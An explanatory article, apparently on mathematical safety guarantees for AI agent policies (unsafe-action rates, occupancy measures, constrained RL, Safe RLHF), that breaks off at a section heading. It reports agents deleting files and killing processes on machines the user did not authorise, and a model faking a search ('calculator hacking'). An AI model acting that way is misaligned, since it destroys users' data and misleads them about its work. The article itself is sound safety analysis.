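# Safety guarantees for policies that hold under any distribution of states

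## What is an unsafe-action rate, and what does it depend on?

In sequential decision theory, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation a system can encounter. Robot controllers, trading programs and chatbots all run policies. An unsafe-action rate is the share of steps on which a policy takes an action that some specification forbids. Developers usually estimate this rate by averaging over a sample of situations, so it can rise or fall when the situations change, even if the policy doesn't. A distribution-independent guarantee is a bound on the rate that holds in whatever situations occur. The vocabulary for stating such bounds comes from the Markov decision process, a model from 1950s operations research that reinforcement learning later adopted.

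### States, actions and transitions

A user asks a file agent, a language model with command-line access, to tidy a project folder. At each step, the agent reads its input, issues one command and receives the result. The input is the *state* $s$, which is everything the agent's choice of command depends on at that step. The command is the *action* $a$, and the policy $\pi$ gives it probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The *transition* probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the file agent, this accounts for what the command prints, whether a connection fails, and what the user types next.

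A language model's state is its whole context. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, defines it as the full sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) so far, including the system prompt, the user's prompt and the model's own earlier output. As *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out, a state consisting only of the latest word, "brown", would lack the history that affects whether "fox" comes next. History matters even more for the file agent. If a listing shows a folder called `build`, the agent should delete it if the user wrote "delete the build folder" twenty messages ago, but not if the user wrote "whatever you do, keep it".

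The drawback of this definition is that it produces too many states to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500{,}000}$ states, so an agent hardly ever encounters the same one twice.

The unsafe-action rate also depends on what counts as one step. *CPGD* (2025) distinguishes a token-level model, in which each token is an action, from a response-level model, in which the entire response is one action. For an agent, the natural unit is often the command. If a command takes 50 tokens, an unsafe-action rate of 0.0002 per command describes the same behaviour as a rate of 0.000004 per token, so rates should be converted to the same unit before they are compared.

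### From one state to a rate

A specification marks, for each state $s$, a set $U(s)$ of forbidden actions. The *per-state unsafe probability* is the total probability that the policy gives to that set:

$$u(s) = \sum_{a \in U(s)} \pi(a \mid s).$$

If the model always picks its likeliest action, $u(s)$ is either 0 or 1. If it samples, $u(s)$ can lie anywhere between.

The forbidden set has to vary with the state, since the same command can be harmless in one context and destructive in another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding agent, warns that instructions as simple as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. The specification also has to use facts that the state contains. "Never delete a file the user still needs" does not meet this requirement when nothing in the context settles which files those are, but "Never delete anything the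 user did not name" does. The latter rule clearly applies to a case in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A user authorised deleting three virtual machines, but the model GPT-5.6 Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it substituted three other machines without asking and killed the processes running on them.

Now let $d$ be a distribution of states, so that $d(s)$ is the share of steps on which the agent is in state $s$. The *unsafe-action rate* under $d$ is the expectation of $u(s)$ for $s$ drawn from $d$:

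$$R(d) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}[u(s)] = \sum_s d(s)\,u(s).$$

Suppose the file agent meets two kinds of state. In routine ones, $u(s) = 0.00001$. In a rare kind, where the folder holds edits that the user made while the agent was working, $u(s) = 0.2$. The numbers are illustrative, but the contrast has a real counterpart: OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they came across a user's edits in the middle of a task, and trained GPT-5.3-Codex against the habit. If the rare kind makes up a share $w$ of all states, the rate is

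$$R = (1-w)\times 0.00001 + w \times 0.2.$$

At $w = 0.1\%$, the unsafe-action rate is about 0.00021, or one unsafe action in roughly 4,800 steps. At $w = 10\%$, it is about 0.02, or one in 50, which is some 95 times higher even though the policy is the same. Even at $w = 0.1\%$, about 95% of the unsafe actions happen in the rare states, so making the agent flawless in routine states would only lower the rate from 0.00021 to 0.0002.

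The example assumes that $u(s)$ is 0.2 in *every* rare state. Suppose instead that it is 0.05 for edits to source code, which make up 80% of the rare states, and 0.8 for edits to a database, which make up the rest. The average over rare states is still 0.2, but it rises to 0.65 if the proportions are swapped. The unsafe-action rate for a category of states can therefore change when the mix of states within that category changes.

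### Where the distribution comes from

In use, an agent's own commands help determine what it reads next, so its states do not come from a fixed list. The *occupancy measure* is the distribution of states that results when a given policy runs in a given environment from a given start.

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of starting states (for a chatbot, of opening prompts) and let $p_t(s)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$. Then $p_0 = \mu$, and each later distribution follows from the one before:

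$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} p_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

This is the finite-horizon form of the flow equation, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives for state-action pairs. The probability of being in $s'$ is the total probability flowing in from the states of the previous step. For a run of $T$ steps, the occupancy measure is the average of the state probabilities over those steps, $d_T(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} p_t(s)$.

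When runs have no fixed length, the usual choice is the discounted form, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$d_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t p_t(s).$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the chance that a run continues after each step; $\gamma = 0.99$ then corresponds to runs of 100 steps on average. Splitting off the term for $t=0$ and applying the step-by-step equation to the rest gives a single equation for the whole measure:

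$$d_\gamma(s') = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d_\gamma(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

The first term is the share of steps that start a run in $s'$, and the second is the discounted inflow from other steps. Some works, including *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024), omit the factor $1-\gamma$, so their measure gives expected discounted visits and does not sum to one.

The occupancy measure depends on the starting distribution $\mu$, the policy $\pi$ and the environment's transitions $P$, so changing any of these can change the unsafe-action rate. Users affect both $\mu$, by writing the opening request, and $P$, by replying along the way.

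Suppose the file agent moves from a routine state to the rare kind with probability $p$ per step, and back with probability $r$. Over a long run the flows in and out balance, $(1-w)\,p = w\,r$, so the share of rare states is $w = p/(p+r)$. With $p = 1/2000$ and $r = 1/2$, that share is 0.1%. In a busy shared folder, where colleagues' edits raise $p$ to $1/18$, it is 10%. The share can also reach 10% in the original folder, with $p$ still at $1/2000$, if the agent gets stuck in rare states and $r$ falls to 0.0045. This might happen because a retrained version no longer asks the user to settle a conflict and keeps working around it. The policy has then changed its own distribution of states, and a developer who rechecked $u(s)$ on the old mix of states would miss the change.

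The rate is linear in the occupancy measure. Write $x(s,a) = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ for the occupancy of state-action pairs. Then

$$R = \sum_s \sum_{a \in U(s)} x(s,a),$$

a plain sum of the entries that fall on forbidden actions. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove the general version, that the expected total reward of any policy is an integral of reward against occupancy. A reward of 1 for each forbidden action and 0 for all others turns their result into an expected count of unsafe actions. In practice linearity means that rates mix the way populations do. If half of an agent's steps come from a team with 0.1% rare states and half from a team with 10%, its overall rate is the midpoint, about 0.0101. It also makes some optimisation tractable: *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the feasible occupancies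 of a finite process as a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that the flow equations carve out, and standard linear programming can search such a region for the lowest or highest rate. The rate is not linear in the policy, though, because the policy affects both $u(s)$ and the states that the agent reaches.

### Rates in published evaluations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, make the dependence on states explicit in their notation. They take conversations from a deployed OpenAI model $Y$, cut each off after a user's message, and let a candidate model $X$ write the next response. The share of responses that show a given misbehaviour is $r(X \to Y)$, which is $R(d)$ with the policy from $X$ and the states from $Y$. Using this method on contexts from GPT-5.5's conversations, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate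 its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. In the system card that reports this forecast, OpenAI also gives results on prompts it chose because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates on those prompts do not represent average traffic.

Comparing two models on fixed contexts isolates the difference in $u(s)$ but leaves out the difference in occupancy, because in real use the new model would also have written the earlier turns. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in their preliminary trials.

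In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, misbehaviour rates seem to change moderately. At the median, they varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt confound the comparison. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment. With a perfect simulation, the largest error from drift in contexts would have been about 2.5-fold. That is far smaller than the file agent's 95-fold jump, but it comes from comparing neighbouring deployments of one product, and they caution against treating it as evidence of robustness to step changes in what a model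 can do.

Comparisons between models also depend on the states. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That ratio could differ on other tasks. For example, a rival to the file agent might have $u(s) = 0.0001$ in routine states and 0.1 in rare ones. Its unsafe-action rate would be half the original agent's if rare states made up 10% of the distribution, but nearly four times the original agent's if they made up 0.01%.

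### What a safety claim can bound

Someone who calls an agent safe may have any of four quantities in mind.

| Quantity | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| $u(s)$, the unsafe probability in a state | the policy and the specification |
| $R(d)$, the unsafe-action rate | also the distribution of states |
| The chance of any unsafe action in a run | also the length of the run and how unsafe actions cluster |
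| The chance of a harmful outcome | also what the environment does with the actions, permitted ones included |

A number $\varepsilon$ is a *uniform bound* on $u(s)$ if $u(s)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state.

The unsafe-action rate does not determine the chance that a run contains an unsafe action. If each step in a 100-step run carries an independent 1% risk, about 63% of runs contain an unsafe action. If instead one run in a hundred starts from a misreading that makes all its steps unsafe, and the other runs are clean, the rate is still 1% but only 1% of runs contain an unsafe action. Laroche and colleagues give a simpler example. One policy repeats an action exactly $n$ times and then stops, while another decides at random at each step whether to stop. With the right probabilities, the two have identical occupancy measures, even though only the first always produces runs of the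 same length.

An unsafe action does not always cause harm. GPT-5.6 Sol killed processes and force-removed worktrees (working copies of a code project) on the wrong machines, and according to its own output, uncommitted work on one of them *may* have been lost. The action was unsafe whether or not anything of value was there. Harm also depends on containment. By default, Codex agents run in a sandbox that restricts file edits to the current workspace and switches off network access. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* includes a complaint from the investor Matt Shumer, who had given his agent full access to his Mac. The agent ran `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files permanently, and he lost almost all of his files.

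Claims about any of these quantities also differ in strength. A *proof* derives the bound from a description of the system and holds whenever that description is accurate. For example, if the sandbox works as designed and stays on, the probability of an edit outside the workspace is zero in every state, but the proof does not cover an unsandboxed command that a user approves. A bound with *statistical confidence* is computed from a sample by a procedure that gives a wrong bound in at most, say, 5% of repetitions, and it applies to the distribution the sample came from. An *estimate* is a best guess without such an error probability. The figure of 8.6 per 100,000 is an estimate, and Williams and colleagues describe forecasts like it as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution".

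Nobody can check the claim that "the agent acts safely 99.98% of the time" without knowing how often each kind of state occurs and whether the figure is an estimated rate or a proven floor for every state. For the file agent, the estimated rate is right when 0.1% of states are of the rare kind and wrong when 10% are. The claim is false as a floor for every state, because the agent acts safely only 80% of the time in the rare states.

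## When does a bound in every state give a bound under every distribution?

A floor on safety that holds in every state also holds for every mix of states, and the reverse is true too. Write $\sup$ for the supremum, the smallest number that none of the values exceeds. Then the highest unsafe-action rate that any distribution can produce is

$$\sup_{d} R(d) = \sup_{s} u(s).$$

A distribution-independent guarantee is therefore the same thing as a uniform bound, and a developer who wants one has to establish the other.

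### The proof

Suppose that $u(s) \le \varepsilon$ in every state. For any distribution $d$,

$$R(d) = \sum_s d(s)\,u(s) \le \sum_s d(s)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon,$$

because the shares $d(s)$ add up to one. The argument uses no other fact about $d$. It makes no difference whether the states come from ordinary users, from a new environment, or from an attacker who has studied the policy and picks the worst state every time.

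Conversely, suppose that $R(d) \le \varepsilon$ for every distribution $d$. For any state $s^*$, the distribution that puts all its probability on $s^*$ (a point mass) has unsafe-action rate $u(s^*)$, so $u(s^*) \le \varepsilon$. The same bound therefore holds in every state.

Optimisation theorists use the same result in a more general form. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision-making when the probabilities are uncertain, states that for any loss, the worst expected loss over all distributions on a set equals the worst loss at any single point in the set. *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (2024) proves a version for distributions that mix point masses with the distribution of a data sample, provided some point in the set is at least as bad as every point in the sample.

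The file agent's $u(s)$ reaches 0.8 when the folder holds a user's edits to a database, so the tightest bound that holds under every distribution is 0.8. That is about 3,800 times the agent's rate of 0.00021 in a folder where 0.1% of states are of the rare kind.

An agent may not spend a whole run in one state. A language model, for example, never returns to the same state within a run, because its context grows at every step. This matters if a guarantee covers every starting distribution but only one environment. When every run starts in $s^*$, that state makes up at least a share $1-\gamma$ of the discounted occupancy measure. A rate of at most $\varepsilon$ then implies only that $u(s^*) \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. To imply $u(s^*) \le \varepsilon$, the guarantee must also cover environments that keep the agent in equally risky states,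 or runs that end after one step.

When states are continuous, a policy that misbehaves only when a robot is exactly 2 metres from a wall will almost never do so if the robot's positions are spread smoothly over the floor. To ignore such cases, we can fix a reference distribution $\nu$ and consider only distributions that give zero probability to every set that has zero probability under $\nu$. The highest rate is then the *essential supremum* of $u$, the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which the set $B = \{s : u(s) > \varepsilon\}$ has zero probability under $\nu$. This is because if $B$ has zero probability, it contributes nothing to any of the averages. If $B$ has positive probability, restricting $\nu$ to $B$ and rescaling gives a permitted distribution whose rate exceeds $\varepsilon$.

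This version is reliable only if $\nu$ is well chosen. A charging dock at exactly 2 metres would keep the robot in the bad position for hours, but any smooth $\nu$ gives that position zero probability. For a language model, whose contexts are discrete, the exemption covers only contexts with a probability of exactly zero, so the bound must hold even in a context that turns up once in a trillion steps.

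### Deterministic policies and shares of states

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so $u(s)$ is always 0 or 1. Its best uniform bound is therefore 0 if it is safe in every state and 1 if it is unsafe in at least one, and can't be a value in between, such as 0.001.

Knowing that a policy is safe in 99% of states does not bound its unsafe-action rate, because the agent may spend all day in a state from the other 1%. The 99% figure gives every state equal weight, whereas the unsafe-action rate weights each state by how often the agent visits it. To get a bound, a developer also has to know how often the bad states occur. If $u(s) \le \varepsilon$ outside a set $B$, then $R(d) \le \varepsilon + d(B)$.

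In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured both the share of safety-critical states (those that offer at least one unsafe action) in which a policy chooses safely and the share of its runs that are free of unsafe actions. They trained small neural networks to cross Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, then fine-tuned them on a second lake with the holes elsewhere and tested them on the first lake again. On a 4×4 lake, the fine-tuned policies chose safely in 88% of the critical states, but only 10% of their runs were free of unsafe actions. In a second game, where the agent should collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, policies trained the same way chose safely in 93% of the critical states, and 100% of their runs were free of unsafe actions because they never reached the states where they would have chosen unsafely.

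The share of critical states that are safe can rise while the share of safe runs falls. Anisimov and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. On a different 4×4 lake, it left 67% of critical states and 30% of runs safe. On an 8×8 lake of the same design, it left 79% of critical states safe but only 12% of runs, probably in part because the routes are longer.

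A rate of exactly zero is the exception. No term in $\sum_s d(s)\,u(s)$ is negative, so the sum is zero only if $u(s) = 0$ wherever $d(s) > 0$. A true rate of zero therefore carries over to every other distribution on those states, unlike a rate of 0.001. A test with no failures is much weaker evidence, because the true rate could still be above zero.

### When the likeliest action is safe

Anisimov and colleagues call a policy safe if its *most likely* action is safe in every safety-critical state, and they assume that the deployed agent always takes that action. If the agent samples instead, this property guarantees very little. Suppose one safe action has probability 0.11 and nine unsafe actions split the remaining 0.89 equally, at about 0.099 each. The most likely action is safe, but the agent takes an unsafe one with probability $u(s) = 0.89$. If only one of $n$ actions is safe, $u(s)$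 can come arbitrarily close to $1 - 1/n$, which is 99.999% for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

SafeAdapt, the method in the paper, enforces a stricter condition that does limit a sampled policy. Suppose a state has $M$ safe actions with a total probability above $M/(1+M)$. Their average probability is above $1/(1+M)$, so at least one of them has a probability above $1/(1+M)$. The unsafe actions have a total probability below $1/(1+M)$, so the most likely action must be safe.

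If a policy samples its actions, the same condition gives $u(s) < 1/(1+M)$, so $u(s)$ is below 1/2 with one safe action and below 1/4 with three. This bound is uniform but loose, and it holds only at the sampling temperature at which the developer checked the condition (temperature controls how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions). Frozen Lake has four moves, and at least one is unsafe in any critical state, so $M$ is at most 3 and the condition can never give a bound below 1/4.

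Below the threshold, raising the total probability of the safe actions can make the most likely action unsafe. In an example from the paper's appendix, two safe actions have probabilities 0.45 and 0.15, and an unsafe one has 0.40. Training changes the safe actions' probabilities to 0.38 and 0.23, and the unsafe action's to 0.39. As a result, $u(s)$ falls from 0.40 to 0.39 if the agent samples its action, but rises from 0 to 1 if it takes the most likely action. The rule for choosing an action from the network's output is part of the policy, and a guarantee proved for one rule does not carry over to another.

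SafeAdapt lists every safety-critical state of the first task. It then computes a box of weight values, centred on the original policy's weights, and proves that the condition holds in all of those states for any weights in the box. After each fine-tuning step, it clips the weights back into the box. The resulting policies stayed safe in every critical state of the first lake. They also scored as high on the second lake as policies without the restriction, except on the 8×8 grid, where they scored 0.88 against 1.00. On the first lake, some of them avoided the holes but did not reach the goal, which a bound on unsafe actions cannot prevent.

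Anisimov and colleagues derive "distribution-independent safety" from the method's guarantee, meaning that the expected number of unsafe actions is zero for any distribution of starting states. This is the equivalence theorem at $\varepsilon = 0$. The result relies on taking the most likely action and on a grid small enough for a program to list every critical state, which is infeasible for the $10^{500{,}000}$ contexts of a language model. The certificate also covers only the holes of the first lake, so it doesn't apply to the different moves that are unsafe on the second.

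### Limits on average cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning seeks a weaker guarantee than a uniform bound. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a cost. The goal is to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost, from a given distribution of starting states, stays below a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this as one of the most popular of seven common formulations.

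If each unsafe action counts as 1 and every other action as 0, the expected discounted total over an infinite run is $R(d_\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, where $R(d_\gamma)$ is the unsafe-action rate under the occupancy measure $d_\gamma$ for that start, policy and environment. With $\gamma = 0.99$, limiting the total to 1 is the same as limiting this rate to 1%.

Very different policies meet this limit. One acts unsafely with probability 0.01 in every state, so it has a uniform bound of 0.01. Another is a file agent that finds database edits in 1% of the states it visits, always deletes them, and never acts unsafely anywhere else. Its rate is

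$$R = 0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01.$$

Its best uniform bound is 1, and if it moves to a team where 30% of states involve database edits, its rate becomes 30%.

The limit does imply, by Markov's inequality, that the share of visited states in which $u(s)$ is at least $\tau$ cannot exceed $R/\tau$. With $R = 0.01$, the agent can be unsafe at least half the time in no more than 2% of the states it visits, and unsafe every time in no more than 1%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* points out that the inequality is sharp, meaning that some distribution attains it. The database-deleting agent attains it at $\tau = 1$.

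Optimising for time saved can favour that agent. Suppose that an unsafe shortcut in state $s$ saves $g(s)$ minutes of work, and that shortcuts do not affect which states come next. The policy that maximises $\sum_s d(s)\,u(s)\,g(s)$ under the limit $\sum_s d(s)\,u(s) \le 0.01$ takes shortcuts first in the states where they save the most time, until it reaches the limit. If shortcuts save ten minutes in database states and one minute elsewhere, a policy that spreads its unsafe actions evenly saves 0.0109 minutes per step, while one that concentrates them in database states saves 0.1, about nine times as much.

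Averages hide differences between runs in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the run. If expected damage is limited to 5 units, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. About 17% of its runs do no damage, and about 13% do more than ten units. If the limit must instead hold with probability one, the optimal policy does exactly five units of damage in every run.

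### Constraints that apply state by state

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, object that an average limit allows any particular state to be unsafe and gives no way to know which states are. They instead require the expected total cost from each starting state to stay below a limit $\ell$. The total from $s$ includes the cost of the first step, which is $u(s)$ on average, so this requirement implies $u(s) \le \ell$ for every state. They prove, by the same averaging step as in the theorem, that a policy that meets the state-by-state limit also meets the average one. They also prove that a policy can meet the average limit without meeting the state-by-state one.

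A bound below 1 cannot always hold in every state. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, it will crash whatever it does. If the specification forbids every available action in such a state, $u(s) = 1$ for all policies and no uniform bound below 1 exists. The specification therefore has to permit at least one action in each state, perhaps braking as hard as possible in the car's case. SafeAdapt makes the same assumption.

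Ma and colleagues train with one constraint per state by averaging over starting states and giving each one its own penalty weight, which a second neural network learns. At its optimum, this method enforces the limit only in feasible states that have positive probability under the starting distribution, and it does so in all of them. The starting distribution in effect serves as the reference $\nu$.

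The term "state-wise" does not always mean that a limit holds in each state. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a limit on the expected cost at every *time step*, averaged over the states the agent might be in at that step. If 1% of the states at each step involve database edits, the database-deleting agent passes with a limit of 0.01. The paper's algorithm uses a stricter measure, the expected maximum cost over a run. For costs of 0 and 1, this equals the probability that the run contains any unsafe action, but it is still an average over starting states and depends on the environment. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates limits on cumulative cost from limits on the probability that a whole run stays safe. With a suitable cost, the first can imply the second, but they are not equivalent.

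The strictest formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues require the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability one. If costs are 0 or 1 and the threshold is below 1, this forces $u(s) = 0$ in every state the policy can reach from the given start. It does not constrain the policy in states that are reachable only from a different start or in a different environment.

### Average limits in language-model training

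Developers of language models have also adopted the average limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its responses. Safe RLHF, a 2023 variant, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, then maximises the helpfulness score while keeping the *expected* harmfulness cost below a threshold. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this as the standard constrained objective. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) says the original aim is to keep the cost of the model's outputs within a threshold, and that constraining the expected cost relaxes this aim to make training feasible. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model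 meets even the average limit.

A limit on an average is also weaker when it applies to harmfulness scores than when it applies to a count of unsafe actions. The score is negative for a safe response and positive for an unsafe one, so a very safe response can offset an unsafe one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model's responses to two prompts score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 although the second response is unsafe. With those two scores, up to two-thirds of responses could be unsafe without the average exceeding the limit. A 1% limit on counted unsafe actions caps their rate at 1% on the training distribution, but a limit on the average of signed scores may not cap it at any useful level.

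Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. They then replaced each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so that safe responses count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe responses fell. The average of $\max(C, 0)$ is zero only if the probability of an unsafe response is zero, so reducing this average to zero would guarantee safe responses to every prompt in the data.

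The maximum has to be taken before averaging. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) takes it afterwards and penalises $\max(\mathbb{E}[C], 0)$. On the two-prompt example that penalty is $\max(-2.5, 0) = 0$, while the average of $\max(C,0)$ is 2.5. The paper acknowledges that its objective enforces safety in expectation rather than for each sample. It argues that enforcing safety for each sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, making optimisation brittle. Peng and colleagues largely agree, calling the search for a model that never gives an unsafe response on the dataset "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)", and their own method aims at safety on nearly all prompts. Any guarantee would also cover only the costs assigned by the learned cost model, which can misjudge a response.

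### Facts that the policy cannot see

The theorem takes $u(s)$ to be fixed by the policy and the specification. That fails if an action's safety depends on something outside the state. Suppose a user asks the file agent to clear a temporary folder that contains `session.db`, and nothing in the context shows whether a running program still has that file open. Let $h$ stand for the hidden fact and $U(s,h)$ for the actions that are unsafe when it holds. Given what the agent sees, the probability of an unsafe action is

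$$q(s) = \sum_h P(h \mid s) \sum_{a \in U(s,h)} \pi(a \mid s).$$

The term $P(h \mid s)$ comes from the environment. If the agent always deletes the file, $q(s)$ is the chance that the file is in use, perhaps 0.1% on developers' laptops and 30% on a live server. The contexts on the laptops and the server could match word for word and occur in the same proportions, so a developer who compared them would find no shift, even though the unsafe-action rate would be 300 times as high on the server.

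The theorem does apply if "state" means the pair $(s, h)$. If $u(s,h)$ denotes the inner sum in the formula, the best bound that holds under every distribution of contexts and hidden facts is $\sup_{s,h} u(s,h)$, so the policy has to be acceptable under the worst hidden fact compatible with what it observes. A simple way to achieve this is to forbid an action in $s$ if *any* possible $h$ would make it unsafe. SafeAdapt's labels treat chance this way, marking a move as unsafe if it has any nonzero probability of leading into a hole. The drawback of such a rule for the file agent is that it can't delete any file that might be open.

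Randomising sometimes helps. Suppose one of two disks holds the only good backup, and the agent has to wipe a disk without knowing which one that is. If it always wipes disk A, its unsafe probability is 1 when A holds the backup. If it tosses a fair coin, the probability is 1/2 whichever disk holds the backup. No policy that must wipe a disk without knowing can guarantee a probability below 1/2, because its unsafe probabilities in the two cases add up to 1. It is far better to run a read-only command first that lists the contents of both disks, because this brings the hidden fact into the state and the agent can then choose safely.

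Another approach, from the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes, is for the agent to keep a probability for each hidden fact and update it with every observation. By itself this doesn't restore a distribution-independent guarantee, because the updated probabilities depend on the ones the agent started with. An agent that deletes a file only when it estimates less than a 0.1% chance that the file is open will keep $q(s)$ below 0.1% if its probabilities match the environment's. If it learned those probabilities on laptops and now runs on a server, 30% of the files it deletes may be open.

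Some hidden facts, such as a user's purpose, are hard to look up. A homeowner and a burglar can type the same question about disabling an alarm. If the specification forbids helping burglars and the chatbot always answers, its unsafe-action rate on that question is the share of people asking it who are burglars. If the specification instead forbids giving anyone the instructions, whether an answer is unsafe depends only on the text. A bound on $u(s)$ would then hold for any mix of people, but homeowners would not get an answer.

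## What does a per-step bound say about a whole run or deployment?

A uniform bound limits the risk at one step, but a user who gives the file agent a long task wants to know whether it will finish without an unsafe action. A company that runs thousands of agents also wants to know how many unsafe actions to expect in a day. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe actions in a run of $T$ steps. If $u(s) \le \varepsilon$ in every state, then

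$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \varepsilon T \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr(N \ge 1) \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the expected number of unsafe actions is at most 0.1, and the chance of at least one is at most 9.5%.

### Why the bounds hold when the environment reacts

The probability of an unsafe action at step $t$ is the average of $u(s)$ over the states the agent might be in at that step, so it is at most $\varepsilon$. The expected number of unsafe actions over $T$ steps is the sum of these probabilities, whether or not the steps influence one another, so it is at most $\varepsilon T$.

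For the second bound, let $X_t$ be 1 if the action at step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a clean run is

$$\Pr(N = 0) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \Pr(X_t = 0 \mid X_0 = \dots = X_{t-1} = 0).$$

Each factor is an average of $1 - u(s)$ over the states the agent might have reached after $t$ safe steps. Every value in that average is at least $1-\varepsilon$, so each factor is too, and the product is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. A user who sees the agent refuse a request may try a craftier one, but this only changes the next state, and the bound holds in that state too.

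The run-level bound is exact when $u(s) = \varepsilon$ in every state the agent visits, so no tighter bound follows from $\varepsilon$ and $T$ alone.

The proof requires the policy to draw each action afresh, with probabilities that depend only on the state. Suppose a policy secretly picks a number from 1 to 100 at random at the start of a run and acts unsafely at the step with that number. An observer who can't see the number would put the risk at 1% for each step, yet every 100-step run contains exactly one unsafe action. The formula with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would allow only a 63% chance of one. The formula doesn't apply because the policy's actions depend on the secret number, so the number is part of the state, and $u(s) = 1$ in the state where the number matches the step. If we know only that each step carries a 1% risk when viewed on its own, the best general limit on the chance of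 at least one unsafe action is the sum of the per-step risks (the *union bound*), which here is $\varepsilon T$, or 100%.

A uniform bound also limits the chance of several unsafe actions. A lemma in *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) covers a sequence of yes-or-no events in which each has probability at most $p$ whatever happened before it. A count of equally many independent events with probability $p$ *dominates* the total, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given $k$. *Probability Trees* (2025) similarly uses the binomial distribution, which describes such independent counts, to bound the number of successes in dependent trials. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, the chance of two or more unsafe actions is therefore at most 0.47%, however the environment behaves.

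### How small the per-step bound has to be

To keep the chance of any unsafe action in a run within a limit $\delta$, a developer needs $\varepsilon \le 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/T}$, which is close to $\delta/T$ when $\delta$ is small. For a limit of 1% over 10,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about 0.000001. The table gives the highest possible chance of at least one unsafe action for several bounds and run lengths.

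| Per-step bound $\varepsilon$ | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The file agent's best uniform bound is 0.8 per step, which is useless for bounding a whole run because the run-level bound exceeds 99% after three steps.

For a whole deployment, $T$ becomes the total number of steps in all runs. If each agent makes its own fresh draws, the chain rule still applies when runs overlap and agents read each other's messages, because all the draws can be listed in order of time. A service with 10,000 runs a day and 1,000 steps per run takes 10 million steps a day. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it could average up to 1,000 unsafe actions a day, spread over as many as 950 runs. Keeping the chance of *any* unsafe action below 1% would require an $\varepsilon$ of about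 $10^{-9}$ for one day and $3 \times 10^{-12}$ for a year. A limit of 1% per run still allows an average of 100 runs a day with an unsafe action.

### Copies that fail together

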